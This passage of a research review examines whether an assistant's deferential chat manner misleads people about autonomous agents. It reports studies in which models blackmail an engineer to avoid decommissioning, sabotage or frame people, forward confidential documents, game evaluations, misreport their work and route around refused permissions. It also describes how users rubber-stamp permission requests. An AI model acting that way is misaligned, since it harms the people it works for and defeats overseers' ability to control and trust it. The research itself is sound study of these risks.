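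Holding back therefore made a competent AI seem cooperative, not incompetent. This matters for the hypothesis because waiting for instructions could hide how assertive the same model would seem as an agent. But initiative is separate from tone, since an AI could take the initiative in a humble tone or a bossy one. The participants also judged the AI's role in a team, not how many tasks it could complete or what harm it might cause.

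### Crossing manner with autonomy

None of these experiments varies both the manner and the autonomy of a system while keeping its ability fixed, then compares people's estimates of its performance with the measured results. An experiment that did so could test most of the hypothesis.

Researchers would begin by running one agent many times in a sandbox on a set of office tasks, such as matching invoices to payments. They would count how often it finished correctly and how often it broke an explicit rule, for example by opening a payroll file it had been told to leave alone. The second count gives R, the warranted risk, for one narrow kind of misconduct, which avoids the dispute about how dangerous agents are in general.

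Participants would then chat with an assistant about everyday matters. For half of them, it would apologise readily, ask permission and credit the user with good ideas. For the others, it would give the same information plainly. Both versions should be equally accurate and sound equally confident. Otherwise, a participant who lowered their estimate after reading "I'm not sure" might be responding sensibly to information about accuracy.

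All participants would then watch a recording of the agent at work, after learning that it runs on the same model as the assistant. In the low-autonomy version, a person approves each step, while in the high-autonomy version, the agent takes the same steps with nobody checking. The agent's messages would be equally plain in both versions, so any effect of manner must have carried over from the earlier chat. A further experiment could make the agent's messages deferential, to test whether they reduce caution without an earlier chat.

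Finally, participants would estimate how many of 100 similar tasks the agent would complete, and in how many it would break a rule. Researchers could pay them more for accurate estimates, to discourage careless guesses. Researchers would have to measure the agent's conduct separately at each level of autonomy, because a person who approves every step will prevent some violations.

The growth in the persona effect is the difference between two differences:

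G = D(high autonomy) − D(low autonomy).

A negative G means that the deferential manner lowers estimates by more when the agent is more autonomous. The invented results below show what different outcomes would mean:

| D at low autonomy | D at high autonomy | G | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −14 | −10 | Deference lowers estimates, and more so at high autonomy |
| −9 | −9 | 0 | Deference lowers estimates equally at both levels |
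| 0 | 0 | 0 | Deference has no effect |
| +5 | +8 | +3 | Deference raises estimates |

Only the first row fits the hypothesis, and it would also have to be true that people's estimates were below the agent's measured performance.

Measuring growth takes many participants. Suppose estimates typically vary by 20 points from person to person. To have an 80% chance of detecting a growth of g points at the usual 5% significance level, each of the four groups needs about

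n = 4 × (2.8 × 20 / g)²

people. For a growth of 5 points that is about 500 per group, or 2,000 in all. Detecting a persona effect of 5 points at a single level of autonomy would take only about 500 people in total. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes an online experiment with a similar four-group design and 1,000 participants. A study of that size could reliably detect a growth of about 7 points.

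Groups that chat with a boastful assistant would be a useful addition. If boasting raised estimates but deference did not lower them relative to the plain manner, this would resemble the pattern in Chen and colleagues' videos. The reason may be that people already expect assistants to be deferential and judge even a plain one accordingly. A null result after a 20-minute chat would not rule out an effect that builds up over years, so a version in which people use the assistant for several weeks would be more convincing.

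Researchers should decide in advance how small an effect they would treat as negligible, say 5 points, so that the results can refute the hypothesis. The claim that the persona effect grows with autonomy would fail if the 95% confidence interval for G lay entirely above −5, for example from −3 to +4. An interval from −12 to +4 would be inconclusive. If the interval for D at high autonomy also lay entirely above −5, deference in chat would not be an important cause of errors about autonomous agents.

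The hypothesis would also fail if people who met the deferential assistant did not underestimate the agent. For example, they might expect the agent to complete 75 of 100 tasks and break a rule in 15, when it actually completes 70 and breaks a rule in 10.

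## Whether a model's conversation predicts its conduct as an agent

People would be right to judge an agent by its manner in chat if that manner predicted what the agent does. The prediction could fail in three ways. A model may be able to do more, or less, in a scaffold than its replies suggest. It may be disposed to behave differently once it has tools. And what it says about itself may not match what it does.

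The gap in ability is the easiest to establish, since a single reply can't show whether a model will fix its own mistakes over hundreds of steps. To establish the other two gaps, researchers have to compare what a model says or does in conversation to what it does elsewhere.

### What models say about themselves

An assistant may tell its user that it always asks before changing anything. Researchers usually collect such self-descriptions with personality questionnaires, most commonly the Big Five inventories. These ask people how much they agree with statements about themselves and score them on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

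Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison with agents' actual behaviour in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 published records of agent runs, removed the unusable ones, and took at most 30 runs for each combination of model, task and scaffold. This left 27,803 runs by 80 models. Another model labelled what the agent was doing at each of 947,383 steps, such as planning, reasoning or executing a command. The researchers calculated 211 features from these labels, such as how often planning follows evaluation, and used a word-counting program to calculate 107 more, such as the share of words that are polite.

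An agent might plan a lot only because its task or scaffold calls for it. For each feature, Zhao and colleagues therefore fitted

feature = average + task effect + scaffold effect + model effect + remainder,

and subtracted the task and scaffold effects. They kept a feature only if it was steady across runs of the same task, ranked the models similarly on different tasks, and differed enough between models. Of the 318 features, 79 passed.

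They then looked for a few underlying tendencies, or factors, that could explain why some features rise and fall together. Factor analysis assumes that

R = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ,

where R holds the correlations between features across models, Λ holds each feature's loadings (how strongly it depends on each factor), and Ψ is what the factors leave unexplained. For example, agents that return to planning after evaluating their work also tend to do so after reflecting on it. These two features have loadings of 0.90 and 0.88 on one factor, and 0.35 and 0.27 on another. The factors therefore predict a correlation of 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.35 × 0.27, or about 0.89.

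Two of the six factors describe an agent's actions. A planful agent keeps stating what it will do next, and a deliberate one analyses what it has just seen before acting. The other four describe its language. Talkative agents write full sentences instead of terse notes, energetic ones narrate their checks with remarks like "Great", and absolutist ones often use words like "never". Zhao and colleagues call the last factor "responsible", but it mostly measures politeness and a sense of working together, through words such as "we", "please" and "thanks".

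These factors were almost unrelated to how the models described themselves. The average absolute correlation with the Big Five scores was 0.11, and none of the correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The reported p-values imply that about 65 models answered the questionnaire. With that many models, unrelated quantities would show an average absolute correlation of about 0.10 by chance.

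Correlations were no stronger between traits and factors that should match. Models with higher self-reported agreeableness wrote, if anything, slightly less politely (a correlation of −0.20). In people, self-reported traits correlate with matching behaviour at around 0.30.

The labels for actions are noisy. When a person labelled 56 of the same steps, agreement beyond chance was only 0.30, where 1 would be perfect. Noisy labels push correlations towards zero, but they can't explain the weak results for the language factors, which come from counting words.

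Models might predict their conduct better if researchers asked about specific working habits. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks and recorded 23 habits, such as when an agent asks its user questions and how it handles conflicting requirements from the user. It also asked 14 of the models to pick the option that best described their usual behaviour. Their answers matched their most frequent behaviour for 50.9% of the habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 34.8%, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 69.6%.

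The models described themselves poorly even though their habits were stable. When Song and colleagues built one profile of each model from half of the tasks and another from the rest, they could match the two about 90% of the time.

### The gap also exists in chat

Questionnaires made for people may contain the wrong questions for language models. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers nobody asked for. The answers grouped into five traits, one of which was deference, meaning that a model stays within the request and withholds judgment. Contreras then collected 2,500 ordinary chat replies from the 25 models, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same traits.

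The average correlation between a model's self-description and people's ratings was 0.09. Only verbosity showed much agreement (0.40), and even that was statistically uncertain. For deference, the correlation was −0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.23). People's ratings of deference were not very reliable, so this result rules out a strong positive relationship but not a modest one. For caution, the correlation was −0.14. This result is more informative because people rated caution more consistently.

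These were chat replies, with no tools or scaffold, so the gap in self-description does not come from autonomy. A user who believes an assistant's account of itself can be wrong about how it behaves both in chat and as an agent.

Persona instructions can also change how a model describes itself without changing how it behaves. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 chat-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks adapted from psychology. About 24% of the links between self-reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant, but only 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, when chance would give 50%. Telling models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable but had no detectable effect on sycophancy, measured by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagreed.

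*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in the advice models give. Models often endorse thinking before acting but then recommend the impulsive option to a user.

### When self-descriptions do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, predicted models' behaviour better by asking narrower questions. Broad traits predict particular actions weakly even in people, so they asked a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game it was about to play, rather than whether it was cautious. They tested 11 models on four behaviours, sometimes giving the task in the same conversation as the questionnaire and sometimes in a new one.

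| Behaviour | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When models stated their intentions and did the tasks in the same conversation, the average correlation between the two was 0.25. Without the implicit bias task, it was 0.40, close to the 0.47 typical of people. On the implicit bias task, the more firmly a model said it would avoid stereotypes, the more of them it showed. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour on the other three tasks, even under these favourable conditions, so part of the failure in earlier studies was due to the questionnaire.

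In separate conversations, however, the relationship between self-description and behaviour disappeared for 9 of the 11 models. On sycophancy, the models described themselves in much the same way in both conditions, but they behaved differently once the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation, because their answers had been acting as a prompt. Sycophancy is also the behaviour closest to deference, so this result is a reason to doubt that a chat can show how deferential an agent will be.

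Someone who chats with an assistant and later gives an agent a job has usually started a new conversation, so the agent doesn't have the earlier chat in its history. It does keep what it writes during a run, so writing at the start that it will ask before deleting files might make it more likely to ask. This is a guess, since Kocielnik and colleagues used psychological tasks rather than agent runs.

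### Polite wording and working habits

Few users give their assistant a questionnaire. They go by its manner, which could reveal something about its conduct even if its self-descriptions don't.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence, though it concerns what agents write as they work, not what they write in chats. Newer agents were less polite (the correlation between politeness and release date was −0.68), which was the strongest trend of the six factors. They were also more planful (0.42). Across models, success at tasks correlated positively with planfulness (0.38) and negatively with politeness (−0.31).

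A person who took an agent's politeness as a sign of low ability would therefore have done slightly better than chance. But politeness accounts for only about 10% of the variation in success, and much of that may arise because older models were both politer and weaker.

Across the 78 models for which Zhao and colleagues published scores, the correlation between politeness and planning is about −0.49, or about −0.3 after allowing for release date. An agent's wording is therefore some evidence of how it works. Some of this correlation may come from the way the factors are built, because an agent that writes "I will now run the tests" is stating a plan in the first person singular, which lowers its politeness score.

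The trend also weakens the version of the hypothesis in which the agent's own deferential messages make people less cautious. If newer agents write tersely and seldom say "please", their messages show people less deference than they would have two years ago.

Developers can change some of an agent's surface habits without changing how it works. Song and colleagues instructed Google's Gemma 4 31B to adopt behaviours that it rarely showed. The share of runs with heavy use of decorative symbols rose from 16.5% to 98.4%, but the share in which the model handled missing information as instructed rose only from 1.6% to 11.6%. An instruction about narrating its work, also a matter of style, had almost no effect.

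### Safety training that did not reach the agent

The important question for risk is whether a model that refuses to do harm in a chat will also refuse when it has tools. Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests address this by placing a model in a fictional workplace, giving it a goal, and offering it an unethical way to achieve it. In one test, the model handles a company's email and learns that a man named Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. The researchers record whether the model threatens to expose him. Other tests give it the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

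Claude 4 models sometimes took these opportunities. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might have had gaps. They now think gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's training to be helpful, honest and harmless had consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough for models that people mainly chatted with but wasn't enough for agents.

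On this account, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from predicting text. It continues the test as if it were the opening of a dramatic story, acting as an AI in such a story might. This fits the persona selection model's idea that post-training brings out one character among many. In a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name explains only part of the misbehavior.

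Kutasov and colleagues also tried a small change to the safety exercises, most of which showed the model a harmful request in a plain chat. They kept the requests the same but added longer, more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were useless for answering the requests. The model then improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests during training. Because the instructions changed too, the tools may explain only part of this improvement. Still, it seems that some of the gap was superficial, and that the model had partly learned to behave well in exchanges that looked like chats.

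Later training can also weaken good behaviour. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* that training models to use search can erode the safety they acquired when they learned to follow instructions.

A model can become safer in chat and more dangerous as an agent. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download, to follow a short constitution of five rules, which included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. One version gave no reasons for the rules, another said the model must follow them because the constitution assigned them, and a third derived them from American interests. The training used documents and single questions, with no agent runs.

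| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers to requests disguised as maths problems | Harmful actions in agentic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Rules without reasons | 0% | 1.4% at most | 6.5% |
| Rules assigned by the constitution | 0% | 1.4% at most | 9.6% |
| Rules based on American interests | 0% | 1.4% at most | 3.7% |

None of the four models answered a plain request harmfully, so that test could not tell the safest agent from the most dangerous one. The test with disguised requests pointed the wrong way, because all three trained models did better than the original there, and two of them did clearly worse as agents. (The third model's 3.7% was not clearly different from the original's 2.4%.)

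In two of the published examples, the agent receives an emailed request to forward confidential technical documents to an outside address. The original model declined, but the trained models sent the documents, and one reasoned that it should comply because this was in line with its instructions. The more obliging agents were more dangerous in these cases, though two examples don't show how many of the harmful actions were of this kind.

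The rule against gaming evaluations carried over no better. The trained models cheated less than the original on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by counting phrases like "grateful", but about as often on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating.

Khursheed and colleagues trained one small model once with each constitution. Another run might have produced different rates, and larger models may generalise better. But large models can also break rules they have identified. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although they had written in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope.

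### When training in chat carried over

Other experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show that training a model on conversations can change how it acts as an agent. They measured how often, on average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. They then trained it on sets of examples of different sizes, measured in tokens (words and parts of words).

| Training examples | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
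|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| The AI faces a dilemma and does not misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemma, with better reasoning in the answers | About 29 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set helped only a little, even though its dilemmas closely resembled the tests and the AI behaved well in every one. The answers often ignored the unethical option without explaining what was wrong with it. When the researchers had the model write answers that discussed its values, misconduct fell to about 3%.

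The advice set was much less like the tests. In it, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant only had to talk the problem through, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. This set still matched the best result from practice dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

To produce the advice set, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to agree more closely with Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the topic and format stayed the same but the reasoning was worse, and misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The conversational format therefore can't explain the advice set's effect. Character carried over from chat to agent when the answers explained well why one course of action was better than another.

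Models that choose blackmail often reason that decommissioning would prevent them from pursuing their goal. In an excerpt from the blackmail test, the model reasoned differently after the advice training. It listed five options, including exposing the affair and complying, and chose to comply because the company's leaders had legitimately approved the decommissioning, even though that decision conflicted with its goal.

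The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misconduct on a broader automated assessment, ahead of both models trained on practice dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of training a model on dilemmas like those in the tests. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it this way, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

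In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate run, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

Deference may have played a part in this success. To improve the model's answers to the practice dilemmas, Kutasov and colleagues gave it instructions that applied only while it wrote those answers. The most effective instruction was to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and object openly to unjust rules, but to leave the final decision to humans. That last part concerns who decides, not how humble the model sounds, and it is unclear how much it contributed.

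Not all the evidence favours teaching reasons. Khursheed and colleagues found little overall difference between constitutions with and without reasons after they had rewarded the models for breaking the rules. But they based every reason on American interests, whereas the advice answers weighed the ethics of each situation, and the models differed greatly in size. The two results may therefore not conflict.

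The tests cover only a few invented situations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful conduct in situations that the tests missed. Training also didn't make the model's self-descriptions consistent, since even Opus 4.5 answered differently depending on whether it was asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think.

### What a deferential manner can hide

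A deferential manner is the most likely to hide a difference in disposition. Claude Sonnet 4 was presumably as courteous when helping with an awkward email before the advice training as after it, although its rate of misconduct in the agentic tests fell from 22% to about 1%. A user can't tell from the courtesy whether the model has learned a principle that will guide it as an agent or only a way of talking. A user who takes the courtesy as a sign of safety will be roughly right in the first case but will underestimate the risk in the second.

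An assistant's deferential manner has less to do with the gap between how capable it seems in conversation and how capable it is as an agent, since a blunt assistant's replies would reveal no more about its ability to do long tasks. Deference could hide that ability only if the assistant also understated what it can do, or if people mistook its humility for incompetence.

When an assistant describes its own behavior, the deferential statement may itself be wrong. An assistant that promises to ask before acting and then doesn't has directly misinformed its user, whatever its tone. A humble tone might make the promise more believable, but none of these studies tested that.

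Misjudging an agent's disposition matters more when nobody supervises it. Suppose two agents refuse the same requests in chat, but one misbehaves in 2.4% of tempting situations and the other in 9.6%, the lowest and highest rates that Khursheed and colleagues found. If a person approves every action, most of the misconduct never happens. If the agents work alone and meet ten such situations, the chance of at least one harmful action is

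1 − (1 − 0.024)¹⁰ ≈ 22% for the first agent, and

1 − (1 − 0.096)¹⁰ ≈ 64% for the second.

The difference between the two agents grows from about 7 percentage points in one situation to about 42 in ten, assuming that the situations are independent and that the rates hold outside the tests. A user who judged the agents by their chats would give both the same estimate, and the error for the more dangerous one would grow as it was given more autonomy. That growth would count as part of the persona effect only if the deferential manner had lowered the user's estimate.

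## How people see the agents they use

People who use an agent see its requests, its reports and the results of its work, so they no longer have to judge it by chat alone. If this evidence corrects the impression they formed in chat, the third link fails for them, and the hypothesis applies mainly to people who have never used an agent.

### What the interface shows and hides

An agent can look much like a chatbot at first. A screenshot in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) shows the opening screen of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, with a text box for requests and a grid of example tasks. Once an agent starts work, the user may see permission requests, progress notes and a closing summary. Most individual actions, such as opening files and running commands, go into a log.

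Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to fix a website that charges customers twice. When the agent requests permission to edit the payment file, the owner is reminded that it can change things, which should make them more careful. But the request also makes them feel in charge, and after thirty harmless requests they may press "allow" without reading. A note that two tests failed and the agent is trying another repair is a sign of its agency, though a long stream of such notes is tiring to follow. The closing summary is the easiest part to read but leaves out the most. In it, the agent might courteously describe the repair without mentioning that it also rewrote the refund rules.

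For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed 115 more. Most survey respondents said they look beyond the agent's summary, with 74% reviewing its changes themselves and 67% checking its logs or reasoning. But 42% said they sometimes skim or skip the reasoning because they are tired, short of time or faced with too much of it. Programmers have good tools for comparing a file before and after a change, while someone whose agent books travel or answers email probably has less to inspect.

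Almost three quarters of the survey respondents believed they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees said they understood only partly or not at all. The two groups answered different kinds of questions, so the gap is hard to interpret. One interviewee could not tell what the agent's sub-agents were doing or what instructions they had.

A summary can also lead users to overestimate an agent's ability if it misreports what the agent did. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had not done a task the way its user expected. They found 6,623, and in about 10% of them the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

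### How long agents run and who stops them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude. Some came from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and others from software that customers built on Anthropic's models. In Claude Code, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

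The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The threshold for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

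Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to ask for approval for an action. People most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

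By asking these questions, the agent itself defers to users. A user might conclude that the agent can't manage alone, or that it will always ask before doing anything important. The second conclusion would be unsafe, because Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang" in these data, meaning its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

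This overhang would exist if users underestimated the agent's ability, as the hypothesis predicts, but also if they judged its ability correctly and watched it closely because mistakes have serious consequences. Many turns may be short because the request was small. If Claude takes 45 seconds to correct a typing error, we can't infer anything about what the user thinks it could do in five hours.

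The February figures also describe a product that has since changed. Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026 the company began making "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Users therefore see far fewer of the permission requests that had regularly reminded them the agent was about to act.

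### What automatic approval means

People who let an agent act without approving each step may trust it too much, may trust it with good reason, or may have found another way to supervise it. Anthropic favours the last explanation because interruptions rise along with automatic approval. Users who don't review each step in advance have to step in after the agent does something wrong.

The numbers are consistent with this account but don't establish it. Experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks, and the interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions they catch. People who dislike an agent presumably stop using it long before their 750th session, so part of the apparent change may come from dissatisfied users leaving.

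Some evidence supports earned trust too. About 32% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they watch an agent less closely once it has performed reliably. Most agent actions are also fairly harmless. In Anthropic's sample of actions by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The best evidence of misplaced trust comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and, partway through, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

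Ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. What matters is whether people approve dangerous commands less often than ordinary ones:

P(approve | dangerous) / P(approve | ordinary) ≈ 0.864 / 0.97 ≈ 0.89.

For a careful reviewer, this ratio would be close to zero. A ratio of 0.89 means that a person's approval is hardly any evidence that a command is safe. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different groups, and the testers were not risking their own files.

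Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a more natural explanation for this drop than a growing belief that the agent is harmless. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that people tire of confirming actions and finds auto mode a better solution, though he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about auto mode's resistance to attacks.

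Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but only 3% of its individual permission requests. The assistant's manner is presumably much the same in both cases, so it can't be the main reason people approve permission requests so readily. The number and monotony of the requests are a better explanation, although people may reject plans for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

Approving an agent's actions is a poor measure of how risky a user thinks they are. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and reading none of the agent's output. They trusted the tool but added, "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Someone like this could rate the risk as high in a survey and still press "allow".

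Letting an agent run without manual approval is not necessarily a mistake. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode, where a classifier does the checking. Users had chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But users who chose auto mode may have judged their own attention accurately.

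### When chatbot users meet an agent

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people keep the judgments they formed in chat once they use an agent. In the study, 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All 20 had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or a similar agent that performs many kinds of action. The students gave it instructions in a chat window and rated it from 1 to 5 after each of five tasks.

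| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wish to approve actions first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said they were concerned that OpenClaw sent the email without showing a preview, even though many thought the email itself was good. One had told the agent to send it and still expected it to pause for review. The submission check had higher stakes but caused less concern, probably because students could inspect the agent's answer before acting on it.

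After the session, 18 of the 20 students rated OpenClaw as riskier than ordinary chatbots, and 14 rated it as more capable. This counts against the third link, because most of the students saw the agent as more dangerous despite its familiar chat window and their years of chatting with obliging assistants.

However, fifteen of the students had already listed security and unintended actions among their concerns before using OpenClaw, so it is unclear how much the session changed their minds. Pochampally and colleagues also compared the agent only with chatbots, not with its measured performance. Someone can rate an agent as riskier than a chatbot and still underestimate it badly. The students watched the agent for less than an hour, on tasks that drew their attention to its actions. A manager who reads only the finished report might react differently.

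### Noticing and predicting what an agent does

When OpenClaw planned the schedule, it also saved a file that nobody had requested. Although these students were attentive, 8 of the 20 wrote that this surprised them. The other 12 may have expected the file, not noticed it, or thought it too trivial to mention.

Salerno and colleagues describe similar surprises at work. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several permission requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued using a different method, and the interviewee could not tell whether that method respected the refusals. Both agents may have stayed within their technical permissions while doing something their users did not intend.

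People can also approve an unwanted action that is right in front of them. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. In most cases where the agent overreached, a person had explicitly approved the action. Letting people write rules in advance blocked even less overreach than having them approve each action. They set most of the rules to "ask", which put the decision off until the agent was running.

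Some kinds of failure are much easier to see than others. Mittal and colleagues showed 73 experienced users descriptions of 23 kinds of failure, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind. They asked how serious each failure was, how easy it would be to notice, and whether the user had experienced it. People expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). Fifteen of 17 people had seen an agent give in to the user against the evidence, but only 5 of 17 had seen one bypass a security control.

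Bypassing a control may simply be rarer. But flattery and excessive agreement appear in the agent's replies, whereas overstepping can happen out of sight. The number of failures that a user knows about is

failures noticed = failures that occur × share noticed.

As an invented example, suppose an agent flatters its user ten times and oversteps ten times, and the user notices nine cases of flattery but only three of overstepping. The agent will seem to the user three times as likely to flatter as to overstep. Experience with an agent can therefore make it seem more deferential than it is, and if people watch agents less closely as they become more autonomous, this distortion will grow. Users would then misjudge the agent's risk, but its persona would not be the cause, because a blunt agent's overstepping would be just as hard to see.

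Users are aware of the danger in principle, since they rated hidden failures as the most serious. But people who had experienced a failure rated it about 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who only thought it plausible. They may have learned that it usually does little damage, or they may have noticed only the mild cases.

Few studies directly test whether users can predict what an agent will do next. They mostly record what surprised people afterwards, which misses wrong predictions that people never discover. Researchers could test this better by pausing a recording of an agent at work, asking viewers for its most likely next step, and comparing their answers with what it did. The recordings should include long runs because, as *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out, an agent can continue for many steps on a false assumption without any visible failure,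 and may return control only after it has taken the important actions.

### Chatbots and companions that take the initiative

A chatbot can seem to have aims of its own even without tools. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for about a month with "Day", a companion they built on Claude Sonnet 4. Participants knew Day was an AI, although it was instructed to present itself as human. Before each session, another model read the earlier chats, updated a profile of the participant and set goals for the conversation. In some weeks Day pressed for more detail about each topic, and in others it claimed to be bored and changed the subject.

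Half of the participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda. One tried to drop a topic and was startled when Day objected, because he did not expect this from a tool. Day ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which also powered ordinary, obliging assistants, so the impression of an agenda probably came largely from Day's instructions. If so, a model's manner can change how goal-directed it seems. Yun and colleagues had no comparison group using a deferential version, so they can't say by how much.

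At the end, the researchers showed each participant Day's profile of them and its goals for their conversations. All 22 saw their earlier chats differently. One said they'd had "no clue" that Day had conversational goals, and another called it "the mastermind of our conversation". Eleven reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them and saw that it had often just been following its instructions. A participant who cared less compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works.

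A chatbot can pursue a goal for weeks without its user realising. Even after learning that Day's goals came from a program, participants did not see it as a mere tool. They still said that it "wanted depth" or had "decided to move on", and 16 still credited it with adapting to them.

People who build such systems can have the same experience. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified AI companions with memory, tools or timers that wake the model while the user is away. One woman had mentioned to her companion that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, it searched the school's website without being asked. She knew she had programmed the wake-up, but felt that the companion had decided for itself what to do with the time.

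These women saw their agents as independent but supervised them in different ways. One removed much of her companion's standing instructions at its urging. Another let hers act freely but required confirmation before it spent money. A third restricted hers to reading files, but only after it had altered some on her computer and broken its own messaging connection.

Seeing an agent take initiative can therefore influence people more than knowing how it works. It is less clear that initiative can also overcome the impression that an agent is a tool, because neither Day nor these companions seemed like tools to begin with. Nine of the ten women regarded their companion as a romantic partner. Several wanted it to have a life of its own, whereas an accountant has no such reason to look for independence in software that matches invoices.

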